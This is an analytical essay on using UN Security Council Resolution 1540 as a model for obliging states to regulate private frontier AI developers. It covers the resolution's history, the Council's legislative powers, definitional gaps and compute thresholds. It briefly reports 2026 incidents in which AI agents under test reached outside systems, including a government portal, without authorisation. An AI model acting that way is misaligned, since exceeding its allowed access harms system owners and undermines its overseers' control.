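# UN Security Council Resolution 1540 as a model for obliging states to police private AI developers

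## Resolution 1540 and the question it raises for AI

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, orders every state to use its own law to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members: five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), each of which can veto a decision, and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. The General Assembly, where all member states sit, can only make recommendations on most matters. By contrast, member states agree under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Chapter VII lets the Council make such decisions in response to a threat to the peace.

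Resolution 1540 interests people who think about the control of advanced AI because private firms build the systems that worry them, and the resolution is one of the few attempts by states to constrain private actors worldwide. It does so indirectly, by obliging states to police those actors.

### How a rule among states reaches a firm

A treaty binds the states that join it. Companies cannot sign treaties and, with few exceptions, cannot break them, because the duties belong to governments. Suppose forty states agree that nobody may make a certain nerve agent. A chemical firm in one of those states remains free to make it until the national parliament passes a statute that bans the work and sets a penalty. Then an inspector has to visit the plant or a customs officer has to stop the shipment, and a prosecutor has to bring a case. The treaty affects the firm only indirectly, by setting what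 the state's law must contain.

This chain can fail in two places. A state may stay out of the treaty and so have no obligations under it, or it may join and then pass no law, which breaches its obligations to the other parties. In both cases, its firms carry on as before.

The treaties on weapons of mass destruction had both weaknesses. Ahlström explains in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 mainly wanted to stop weapons from spreading among states. Only the chemical convention spells out in detail that its parties must pass criminal laws against individuals. The biological convention has a less detailed clause to the same effect, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty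 has none. The export control regimes, which were informal clubs of supplier states, could change their guidelines quickly, but most countries did not belong to them.

### The origin of the resolution

For years this troubled few governments. The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo attacked Tokyo with nerve agent in 1995, but by Ahlström's account the spread of such weapons to non-state actors stayed off the international agenda until the attacks of 11 September 2001. The fear after those attacks was that terrorists would buy such weapons.

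The exposure of Abdul Qadeer Khan's network in 2003 drew attention to private sellers of nuclear technology. Khan was a Pakistani scientist who had played a central part in his country's uranium enrichment. He and his partners privately sold centrifuge technology, which is used to enrich uranium, to customers including Iran, Libya and North Korea. The treaties addressed the states that bought from the network, but the suppliers were businessmen and engineers spread over several countries, some of which had little law against what they did. Malaysia, where a factory made centrifuge parts for the network, did not pass a general statute on strategic exports until 2010.

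One remedy was to amend the treaties, but Ahlström thought this unattractive, particularly for the nuclear and biological treaties, because the talks would probably have stalled. The United States went to the Security Council instead. In a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution calling on all UN members to make proliferation a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials on their territory. He also offered American help to any country that needed it to set up such controls, as Kucia reported in *Bush Calls on UN to Curb Proliferation*.

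The drafting took seven months, mostly in private. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will writes in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* that an American draft began circulating among the five permanent members in December and stayed among them for months. Other governments resented this, and the Council held an open meeting on 22 April 2004 at the request of some of them. Reaching Critical Will lists 48 states as speakers. Ahlström writes that most delegations agreed with the substance, and that most also had reservations about the Council legislating for other states.

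Six days later all fifteen members voted in favour. The UN Security Council's record of the meeting (2004) lists seven sponsors: France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Those that voted for the resolution without sponsoring it included China and Pakistan, Khan's own country, which then held an elected seat. In *Statement on the United Nations Security Council's Resolution*, Bush described the result as an answer to his call of the previous September. The resolution went somewhat further than he had asked for in public. He had wanted the Council to "call on" states, and in Council usage "calls upon" is generally not binding. The central paragraphs of the adopted text instead begin with the binding term "Decides".

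The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* places three main obligations on states. They must not support non-State actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. They must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-State actors from making, acquiring, possessing, moving or using these weapons or their means of delivery. They must also establish domestic controls over the weapons and related materials, including accounting, physical protection, border checks and export licensing. Under the resolution, a non-State actor is a person or entity that acts without the lawful authority of any state in the activity concerned. Ahlström notes that this definition applies regardless of motive, so it covers a profit-seeking network like Khan's as well as a terrorist group. The 1540 Committee, made up of all the Council's members, monitors what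 states do and receives their reports but cannot impose sanctions. At a Council meeting in March 2026, the British delegate, MacNaughtan, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, still called the resolution the only universal and legally binding instrument of its kind.

### Why AI invites the comparison

Nuclear weapons began as government projects and governments still own them, but private companies now lead the development of advanced AI. Chesterman (2025) argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power. The models behind systems like ChatGPT have their roots in publicly funded universities, yet by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Money explains much of this shift. In 2021 the US government set aside 1.5 billion dollars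 for academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent about as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Around 70 per cent of people with new doctorates in AI now go to industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades ago. A government that wants to control the most capable systems therefore has to control the companies that build them.

In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, reached outside systems without authorisation while being tested or trained at several firms. These systems included an Australian government portal. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published accounts of such incidents. The incidents bear little resemblance to the Khan network's smuggling, since they arose from the ordinary work of lawful companies. But both show that a state can suffer from private activity that takes place under another state's law, without having a direct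 say over what that law requires.

Writers looking for a binding model for AI often start with agreements other than Resolution 1540. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for instance, finds its strongest precedents in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, each of which has an international agency that inspects but binds only the states that chose to join. Resolution 1540 has no inspectors, but it binds states without their signature and has addressed private actors from the start. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* already uses the resolution's record as a pattern for putting agreed norms on state and private behaviour in cyberspace into practice.

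### Two uses of Resolution 1540 for AI

Two different proposals are easy to confuse. Governments could apply the existing resolution to weapons built with the help of AI. Or the Council could pass a new resolution, on the same pattern, that obliges states to control dangerous AI development by private actors (an "AI resolution").

Resolution 1540 already requires every state to criminalize a terrorist's attempt to grow a pathogen. That duty is the same if he uses a chatbot to work out how, although the chatbot may make the crime easier to commit and harder to detect. The resolution does not apply to a firm that trains a model able to break into computer networks without human direction, however much damage the model could do, because no nuclear, chemical or biological weapon is involved. Only an AI resolution would cover that firm.

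Most of what people have written about 1540 and AI belongs with the terrorist and his chatbot. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, wants to widen the resolution so that it expressly covers the effect of AI on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines to help states apply the new provisions. She sees several points of contact. An autonomous system specially designed to deliver such a weapon would already count as a "means of delivery". AI can also lower the technical barriers to making one. Her boldest suggestion is that generative AI might itself become a weapon of mass destruction, through mass deception and political manipulation. For this she leans on a consultancy's ranking of the top risks of 2023 and on a report about extremist propaganda, and neither gets her far: propaganda can do great harm without belonging in a category with nerve gas. (She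 also cites OpenAI's risk ratings of late 2023, which put help with such weapons at "low". Ratings that old say little about current models.)

Punzi also thinks the resolution leaves out dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, because its provisions concern things made specifically for proliferation. This seems too strong, since the duty to control related materials covers equipment and technology on the lists of treaties and supplier arrangements, much of which has civilian uses. The problem for AI is more that hardly any of it is on those lists.

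Kim (2024) examines that difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the UN's crime and justice research institute, UNICRI. Kim starts with the official deciding on an export licence, who weighs at least four things: what the item could do in a weapons programme, where it is going, what the buyer says it is for, and who the buyer is. AI makes the first three less useful for that decision.

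- AI is a set of techniques that turn up in almost every industry, so a list of controlled AI items is hard to write. When the United States tried in 2020 to control certain software for analysing satellite and aerial imagery, part of its definition described a common type of neural network, and companies objected that this covered ordinary image recognition.
- A buyer can retrain a model for another purpose with little data. In one study that Kim cites, researchers took a surveillance model trained on daytime pictures and adapted it to night-time use with infrared images alone. The declared use therefore proves little.
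- Software travels by e-mail, and a buyer can rent computing power over the internet without importing a single chip, so the destination of the hardware proves little either.

The third problem is the identity of the buyer, which Kim sees as politically sensitive. States agree about the best-known terrorist organisations but about few others. If one government refuses a licence because it distrusts a customer, the customer's government may take the refusal as a judgement on itself, and a resolution about non-State actors could then lead to rivalry between states. Kim's modest remedy is a common understanding of how to tell non-State actors from State actors. The article is about keeping AI out of weapons programmes, but the first two problems would affect an AI resolution at least as much, since it too would have to define what it controls.

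Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, comes closest to proposing something new. She rejects Punzi's reading of "means of delivery" because, she argues, AI improves delivery systems without being one, and she does not think AI fits under related materials either. She is concerned with AI-enabled weapons such as autonomous drones, whether or not they carry anything nuclear, chemical or biological. Her main example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that may have picked and attacked targets without human control in Libya in 2020. Nicolini concedes that this finding remains contested. She also describes the drone's users as militias, and therefore as non-State actors, but reports that Turkish drones served the UN-recognised government in Tripoli. Under Resolution 1540, people who fight under a government's lawful authority are not non-State actors.

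Nicolini suggests two options for the Council. The first is to amend Resolution 1540 to cover AI and widen the Committee's mandate. This would build on duties that states already understand, but technologically advanced countries would probably resist it. The second is to adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies that would define AI-enabled weapons, oblige states to control access to cloud computing for AI training, and create international oversight of private AI development. The last two measures would directly affect frontier developers, the firms that train models at or near the highest level of capability. But Nicolini describes this option in only a few lines, without draft text or an explanation of how the oversight would work, and her purpose throughout is to control weapons and military technology. She expects that such a resolution would need consensus in the Council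 and could take years.

Governments have stayed closer to the existing text. At the Council's briefing on the 1540 Committee on 16 March 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, named AI, gene editing and synthetic biology as technologies that could serve proliferation and asked for global frameworks to govern them, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). He also attacked the abuse of export controls in the name of non-proliferation, so his call for global frameworks had limits. The UAE Mission to the UN has told the Council that non-State actors might misuse AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction, and that governments and technology companies should build safeguards together. Both statements treat AI as a tool in somebody else's weapons project. A resolution to control dangerous AI models themselves remains hypothetical, and any wording for one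 is illustrative.

The wider question is whether states can keep dangerous AI in check without a central power above them. Some people hold that they can't, because developers could move to any state that declined to act. Few governments want such a power. Michael Kratsios, the US president's assistant for science and technology, told a UN meeting that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that the great majority of global norm-making on AI is non-binding. Resolution 1540 falls between world government and voluntary norms, because the Security Council imposes the duty and each state carries it out through its own laws, police and courts. It has been in force for twenty-two years, long enough to see whether states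 with no common government can control private actors this way. If they have struggled to do so for weapons that nearly every government fears in private hands, they are unlikely to find it easier with a technology that many of them want their own firms to build.

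## The Security Council's power to make law for every state

The Council's power to impose such duties comes from the UN Charter, the treaty every state accepts when it joins the UN. Four Charter articles, used in sequence, allow nine of the Council's fifteen members to bind all 193 UN members if no permanent member uses its veto.

### Four articles of the Charter

Before the Council can use Chapter VII, Article 39 requires it to determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The General Assembly defined aggression in 1974, but the other two terms have no agreed definition, and Ahlström reports that lawyers allow the Council "considerable discretion" in applying them. The Council made its determination in the first sentence of Resolution 1540, which declares the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery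 a threat to international peace and security. That wording covers proliferation to states as well as to private groups. The Council had already declared proliferation a threat twelve years earlier, at a meeting of heads of state and government in January 1992, and had returned to the point several times since.

Once the Council has found a threat, Article 41 lets it choose measures short of armed force. The article gives examples, such as cutting off trade, but doesn't mention ordering states to pass a criminal statute or setting up a criminal court. In 1993 the Council nevertheless set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, the first man the tribunal tried, argued that the Council had no power to create it. In 1995 the tribunal's appeals chamber ruled that the Article 41 list is only illustrative. The tribunal was not an ideal judge of its own legality, but no other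 court was going to decide the question. Ahlström relies on the same reading of Article 41 to bring Resolution 1540 within the Charter.

Article 25 makes the chosen measure binding, because in it members agree to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". That phrase can be read to mean that a state must obey only decisions within the Council's powers. Some lawyers reject this reading because it would let each government judge for itself which decisions those were. There is also no settled procedure for judicial review, so a state that thinks the Council has exceeded its powers can protest or delay complying but cannot simply appeal.

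When a state's duties under the Charter conflict with its duties under another agreement, Article 103 gives priority to the Charter. After the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, the Council demanded that Libya hand over the two suspects, while Libya claimed a right under a 1971 convention on crimes against aircraft to try them at home. In 1992 the International Court of Justice took the provisional view that the Council's decision prevailed.

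Resolution 1540 makes little use of this priority. One of its paragraphs provides that nothing in the resolution should conflict with the three main weapons treaties or alter the work of the agencies that verify them. An AI resolution might need Article 103 more. If it obliged states to license exports of chips or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), some governments would object that their trade agreements forbid such restrictions. The Council's supporters could reply that, under Article 103, the obligation to license prevails over those agreements.

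### From particular crises to general duties

Before 2001, the Council had used Chapter VII creatively to administer territories, draw a border and set up tribunals. Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that all these measures concerned a particular conflict in a particular place.

Resolution 1373 had no such tie. The Council adopted it on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on the United States, and ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Other resolutions of the period required states to freeze the assets of al-Qaida and the Taliban, but Resolution 1373 applies to anyone, anywhere, who commits or finances terrorist acts. It took much of its content from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing that was not yet in force, so states that had never joined the convention were bound by several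 of its rules. Costa Rica's delegate told the General Assembly that the Council had, for the first time, "enacted legislation for the rest of the international community".

Resolution 1540 also has no end date. An ordinary Chapter VII measure lapses once it has achieved its purpose, but Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, saw no end in sight to the fight against terrorism or proliferation. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking stock*, notes that Resolution 1373 remains in force as part of what some call an eternal war.

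Resolution 1540 followed the same design. Ahlström describes the threat it addresses as abstract, with no reference to a country or an incident. Talmon recounts that in the month the resolution was adopted, the Council's president, the German ambassador Gunter Pleuger, spoke of a first step and expected the Council to do more and more legislative work of this kind.

Resolution 2178 (2014) also obliged states to make it a serious crime to travel abroad to join a terrorist group, and Resolution 2396 (2017) obliged them to require airlines to hand over passenger data. Hou (2023) also counts the Council's measures against migrant smuggling as legislation. The airline rule is the closest precedent for AI in one respect, because it burdens lawful businesses that are not suspected of wrongdoing. However, Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, finds that the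 Council has largely refrained from such resolutions over the past decade, having learned from its experience with Resolution 1540.

### May fifteen states legislate for all?

Pakistan objected most bluntly. On 22 April 2004 its ambassador, Munir Akram, said that the threat from non-State actors was not imminent and that existing treaties already dealt with it. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that he also said a body in which five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes was not the right one to oversee non-proliferation. He complained that the Council was imposing obligations that governments and "sovereign legislatures have not freely accepted". India, which had no seat on the Council that year, warned that Council legislation backed by Chapter VII could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Talmon lists Cuba, Mexico, Nepal and Namibia as having similar concerns.

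Both countries had nuclear weapons and had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they had reason to fear that the resolution would impose the treaty's obligations on them indirectly. The American delegate assured the meeting that it would not force any state to adopt a treaty it had not joined. But states without nuclear weapons also had grounds to object. A state normally gives up some freedom to legislate by negotiating a treaty and then submitting it to its parliament. Under Resolution 1540, the Security Council imposed the duty first, and parliaments then had to pass laws to match it.

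Scholars turned this into two legal arguments. The first, which Ahlström attributes to Happold among others, is that Chapter VII powers exist only for specific situations. Ahlström replies that this restriction comes from the Council's past practice and that Article 39 contains no such limit. Opponents of the power therefore have to rely more on the Charter's general structure than on its words. The second argument rests on the Charter giving the Council and the General Assembly only an advisory role in the general regulation of armaments, and on the International Court of Justice's 1986 holding that states must respect only those limits on their weapons that they have accepted. This argument would be much weaker against an AI resolution, because a commercial model is not ordinarily an armament.

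Defenders also point to what states did. All fifteen Council members, including Pakistan, voted for the resolution. Russia, one of the sponsors, said the Council was "not only entitled" but obliged to act, according to the United Nations summary of the April debate. The Council reaffirmed the resolution under Chapter VII in 2006 and has kept the resolution's Committee running since. Lawyers also treat how members apply a charter as evidence of its meaning, and Marschik suggests that acceptance in practice could even validate a decision that originally exceeded the Council's powers. Resolution 1373 had set an encouraging example. Jeremy Greenstock, the British diplomat who chaired its committee, said governments came to his meetings with questions about substance, not the complaints about the Council that they might well have had.

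The unanimous vote is limited evidence of wider support, because only the Council's fifteen members took part. The other 176 members of the UN had no vote on duties that would bind them too. Even the Council's ten elected members joined the negotiations only for the last month, according to the Arms Control Association. American officials were also keen to finish before the Council's presidency passed to Pakistan in May.

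Some of the votes were also conditional. The Pakistan Mission to the UN's explanation of vote, *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, states that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". Pakistan said it voted yes because the sponsors had promised that the resolution would only fill a gap in international law and would leave the content of legislation to each state. Britain also denied that it was legislating. Because the sponsors won the vote partly by denying the power, the vote is weak evidence that the power exists.

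State practice is better evidence, though it is mixed. Two years after the Council adopted Resolution 1540, 62 states had still not submitted a first report. Ahlström concluded that acceptance was far from universal, but acknowledged that some of these states had practical reasons for not reporting. Wang rejects the idea that the Council has a legislative power, yet holds that Resolutions 1373 and 1540 bind states. The debate seems to have settled there. Few people now try to avoid Resolution 1540's obligations by calling it unlawful, but governments have not agreed in advance to accept another resolution like it.

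### Limits that defenders accept

Serious commentators agree that the Council's power to legislate has limits. The Tadić judges upheld its power to create their tribunal, but they also said that the Charter does not place the Council above the law. The Institut de droit international (2017), an association of international lawyers, similarly concludes from a 2012 General Assembly declaration that the Council's decisions, too, must respect the rule of law.

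A legislative resolution therefore has to serve international peace and be necessary for that purpose. Talmon points to several Charter articles that authorise the Council to take "necessary" measures. Proportionality follows from much the same idea, since a rule that goes far beyond what the threat requires is hard to call necessary. Both tests leave a lot of room for judgement, and the Council applies them to itself.

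In 2004 many governments also wanted the Council to step in only where a treaty was missing. Iran's delegate understood the draft as an attempt to fill a gap, though he had serious questions about it (*Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*). Egypt wanted any such measure to last only until states could conclude a treaty, and Malaysia, Nigeria, Namibia and Kuwait made similar points. Even China's ambassador, who voted for the resolution, preferred a global treaty in the longer run, but no treaty has replaced the resolution.

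National and regional courts can provide a check that the Council lacks. The European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because his name was on a Council list of people linked to al-Qaida. In 2008 the Union's highest court annulled the European law that carried out the Council's resolution, as it applied to him, because he had not had a proper chance to answer the evidence. The court left the resolution itself in place. A frontier AI developer could challenge a national AI statute in the same way.

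### Could the Council treat private AI development as a threat to the peace?

The UN Charter's text probably allows the Security Council to require every state to police private AI developers. Article 39 does not require harm to have already happened. No terrorist had ever set off a nuclear weapon when the Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, despite Pakistan's protest that the danger was not imminent. The harm also does not have to be intended. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola epidemic a threat to international peace and security, although it did not impose binding duties on every state.

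Most AI development is lawful and useful, but this also matters little, because the same is true of most work with enriched uranium, industrial chemicals and pathogens. Resolution 1540 leaves that work legal and obliges states to ensure that the materials are accounted for, guarded and exported only under licence. Its preamble says that controls should not hamper peaceful cooperation and that peaceful purposes should not serve as a cover for proliferation, and an AI resolution could use almost the same wording.

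The case for a finding is then fairly simple. A dangerous model can cause harm across borders, and other countries may be unable to stop it once someone has copied its weights. If one state fails to control its developers, its neighbours share the risk. Resolution 1540 follows the same reasoning. For AI, that reasoning no longer rests only on forecasts, because in the 2026 incidents AI agents got into outside systems without authorisation.

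Those forecasts differ in kind from the ones of 2004. Governments then disagreed about whether terrorists would get a nuclear weapon, but everyone knew what the weapon would do. With the gravest AI risks, experts disagree about whether the danger exists. If the Council made a finding anyway, fifteen governments would be settling a scientific dispute by vote, and the Council could probably then do the same with other new technologies whose catastrophic risks are disputed, such as biotechnology and geoengineering.

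The gap-filling argument is also weaker for AI, because Resolution 1540 was built around treaties that most states had already joined, and very little comparable law exists for AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI, and that convention does not specifically address the risk of human extinction. The Security Council would be writing the first global rule, which is what Pakistan's conditional vote was meant to prevent.

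This objection seems strong against a finding that "advanced AI development" threatens the peace, but much weaker against a narrow one. For example, the Council could limit its finding to the uncontrolled development or release of models that can, in tests, carry out destructive attacks on essential networks without human direction. Members would still argue about the tests, but they would have something they could measure. The duties could also be narrow, such as assessing these models before release and protecting their weights from theft, which would help with proportionality. A general ban on large training runs would be much harder to justify as necessary, because it would stop useful models along with dangerous ones.

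The Council had called weapons proliferation a threat for twelve years before it legislated on it, and it has made no comparable series of findings on AI. A statement without binding duties would be a more usual first step.

### Do states already have to regulate dangerous AI?

Druzin and colleagues argue that existing international law obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI. If they are right, a Council decision would be less novel, since it would spell out an obligation that governments already have.

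Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 UN conference on the environment, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Treaties and courts have since applied the idea to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it is now a general principle of international law and that it covers AI, where scientists disagree about whether the worst danger exists.

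The second step is the right to life, which states owe to individuals under human rights treaties and, the article argues, under customary law. The right does not bind AI companies directly, but it requires states to protect people from others, and even from natural disasters, as well as to refrain from killing them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable" threats, whether or not anyone dies. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous activities through rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. If running an AI laboratory counts as a dangerous activity, states must regulate it too.

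The precedents give this attractive analogy less support than they seem to. One of the European cases concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where a methane explosion killed 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities of that danger almost two years before, whereas the existence of the hazard from AI is in dispute. Another of the article's examples is a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia over rising seas, in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat ten to fifteen years away. The Committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because those years left Australia time to act. A government that believes dangerous AI is a decade away could argue that it also has time to act.

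The precautionary step also has problems, several of which Druzin and colleagues record in their notes. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. At least one specialist limits the principle to the environment. On another reading, precaution permits a government to regulate under uncertainty but does not require it to. That could still help a state defend its AI rules in a trade dispute, for instance, but it would not oblige a reluctant state to adopt any.

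Druzin and colleagues also discuss a stronger version, under which developers would have to prove a model safe before selling it, but concede that this has too little international support so far. Critics such as McGinnis want to hold off on regulation until governments know more, because they see the benefits of AI as certain and the catastrophe as speculative. In reply, Druzin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution, who accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. That is a decent argument for a policy, but it is not enough to show that 193 states are already breaking the law if they don't adopt it.

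The claim is therefore plausible for known dangers but weakly supported for speculative ones. A state may well be in breach if it does nothing about a model made on its territory that it knows can help people kill. Even then, the duty is vague, because each government can largely choose how to meet it, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of the regulation to others.

A Council decision would add most here. It could name the activity, list the laws that every state must pass, and require reports on them. It would apply to states outside the human rights treaties, such as China, which signed the covenant on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. Under Article 103, it would also prevail over trade agreements, which a general principle of precaution does not.

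Human rights law, however, has the advantage that people in many countries can complain to an international court or committee, as the islanders did, if they think the state has failed to protect life. Resolution 1540 gives individuals no such right, and an AI resolution modelled on it would leave it to governments to complain about each other.

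## Who and what the rules would cover

If the UN Security Council legislated on AI, its resolution would have to identify whose conduct states must police and what they must control. The Council did both in Resolution 1540 with a footnote that defines three terms for that resolution only.

### The footnote

The term "non-State actor" covers anyone who lacks a state's "lawful authority" for the activity in question, regardless of who owns the entity. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, consider the definition wide enough to cover an ordinary company that, for example, transports chemical weapons without the government authorisation it needs. By the same logic, it covers an official who sells from a state stockpile on his own account. Khan was hard to classify because he had run a government laboratory, and his status depended on whether Pakistan's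 government had approved his sales, which it denied. Experts who met in Washington in 2011 to discuss nuclear smuggling found the concept "particularly fuzzy", according to the Nautilus Institute's *Legal Cooperation to Control Non-State Nuclear Proliferation* (2011).

Resolution 1540 defines means of delivery as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver the weapons and are "specially designed for such use", which excludes piloted aircraft. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst think the phrase includes systems modified for the purpose, so a farm drone rebuilt to spray nerve agent would probably count, but an unmodified one would not. Earlier drafts covered anything intended for such use, and the narrower wording protects ordinary trade in drones and rockets. Ahlström points out that the definition adds little for chemical and biological weapons, since their treaties already ban specially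 designed delivery equipment. A general-purpose AI model does not meet the definition because its developer does not design it for any one use.

A footnote to the resolution defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that could serve a weapons programme and that also appear in relevant treaties, in supplier arrangements or on national control lists. Ahlström complains that the footnote doesn't say which treaties, which arrangements or whose national lists count. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the 1540 Committee neither endorses nor requires any list, and each state may adopt the one it considers appropriate. Pakistan had wanted this freedom in 2004, arguing that nobody could impose the lists of "closed regimes" on states outside them. The regimes were small. The Australia Group, for example, which covers chemical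 and biological items, had little more than thirty members. By 2006, 66 states had chemical items on their lists, 61 had nuclear items and 59 had biological ones.

The borrowed definition also has a gap. Nautilus reports that the resolution doesn't cover radiological materials, which are used in "dirty bombs" to scatter radioactivity without a nuclear explosion, and that other conventions and codes cover them only unevenly. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst had given terrorists with dirty bombs as an example of what the resolution does cover. Specialists could therefore disagree about a fairly basic case, even with decades of nuclear law to draw on.

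The footnote does not define nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The drafters could leave them undefined because governments broadly knew what they were, and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons describe them in some detail. The drafters also avoided relying on terms that would have caused trouble. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, observes that the resolution makes no operational use of "weapons of mass destruction" and does not depend on a definition of "terrorist". An AI resolution would be harder to draft because no treaty settles what "dangerous AI", "frontier model" or "superintelligence" means.

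### When a licence takes a firm out of scope

Resolution 1540's definition of a non-State actor would work badly for AI companies because it excludes anyone acting under the lawful authority of a state. A frontier developer training a model under a contract with its defence ministry would fall outside the definition for that work. A developer licensed by a national AI regulator could argue that it does too.

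A developer in a country with no AI law is harder to classify, because no state has forbidden or authorised its training run. The absence of a law probably does not count as authority, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst's example of the missing permit supports that reading. The firm would then be covered while its government did nothing, but would stop being covered once the government issued a licence, however lax. A haven state, meaning one whose weak law or enforcement lets a developer do what others forbid, could exploit this by handing out licences. Because the definition refers to the authority of "any" State, the firm might rely on that licence while training its model in a data centre in another country. The country with the data centre could still apply its own law, but the resolution's ban on non-State actors would not oblige it to.

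The exemption for companies acting with their government's permission does much less harm in Resolution 1540 than it would in an AI resolution. A chemical company cannot avoid the rules by getting permission to make nerve agent, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its government to make it too. The nuclear powers also needed an exemption like this, because private contractors run the American nuclear weapons laboratories. No treaty forbids a government to build a dangerous AI model or to let a company build one, so an AI resolution with the same exemption would let companies build such models whenever their governments agreed.

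The third operative paragraph of Resolution 1540, on domestic controls, offers part of a remedy because it does not mention non-State actors. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that states must control the weapons and related materials no matter who holds them, including industry and the state itself. For example, a fully licensed nuclear fuel plant must still account for its uranium and guard it.

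Drafters could close the AI gap in at least three ways (the wording here is only illustrative).

- They could apply the duties to "any person or entity other than an organ of a State, whether or not a State has authorised its activities". This would catch licensed firms and defence contractors. It would leave out government laboratories, so a state could move a project into a ministry, and state-owned companies would cause arguments. Governments would also want an exception for military work, which is difficult to confine when the same model serves an army and an insurance company.
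- They could keep the authority test but recognise a licence or contract only if it imposed the resolution's minimum safeguards. A rubber-stamp licence would then protect nobody. The trouble is that each government would judge its own licences.
- They could drop the actor, as the third paragraph of Resolution 1540 does, and require every state to secure all models above some line on its territory. This would reach state programmes, though it would limit only how they guard their models and not what they build.

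The last of these would require the least of the major powers, which have their own reasons to stop thieves from copying a military model. Combining it with the first would place the full set of duties on private development and require governments to keep their own models secure, without restricting state development. Anyone who fears the technology more than its owners would see that as a serious omission, but Resolution 1540 treats the nuclear powers in a similar way.

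None of these drafts covers an AI agent that breaks into a network on its own. The agent is not legally an individual or entity. Its developer is, but the developer may not have attempted anything, and Resolution 1540's prohibitions are about people who try to get weapons or help others get them. To cover such accidents, an AI resolution would have to impose a duty of care on the firm that runs the agent.

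### What AI has in place of control lists

Kim explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI is generally controlled only when it relates to an item on a control list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, controls the information required to develop, produce or use any item it lists. An engineer who writes software to detect faults in equipment for making controlled materials may therefore need a licence, even though the same techniques are used to monitor civilian factories. Because this rule depends on the equipment being listed, it does not cover a model that is dangerous without such equipment.

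AI also lacks an established technical body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose responsibilities Resolution 1540 expressly leaves unchanged. The nearest equivalents are national or regional, such as the scientific panel of 60 experts that the European Commission can draw on (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that 20 other countries have signed it. The European Union backs the idea, while the United States opposes international regulation of AI. Even if the body is created, monitoring safety is a different job from writing a list that 193 states must apply.

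An AI resolution would thus have to choose what to control. The main candidates are training compute, measured capability, model weights and chips.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, so a state can impose conditions before the model exists.

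For a standard language model the estimate needs only two figures: the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text, counted each time the model processes them). Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. Hence:

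training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

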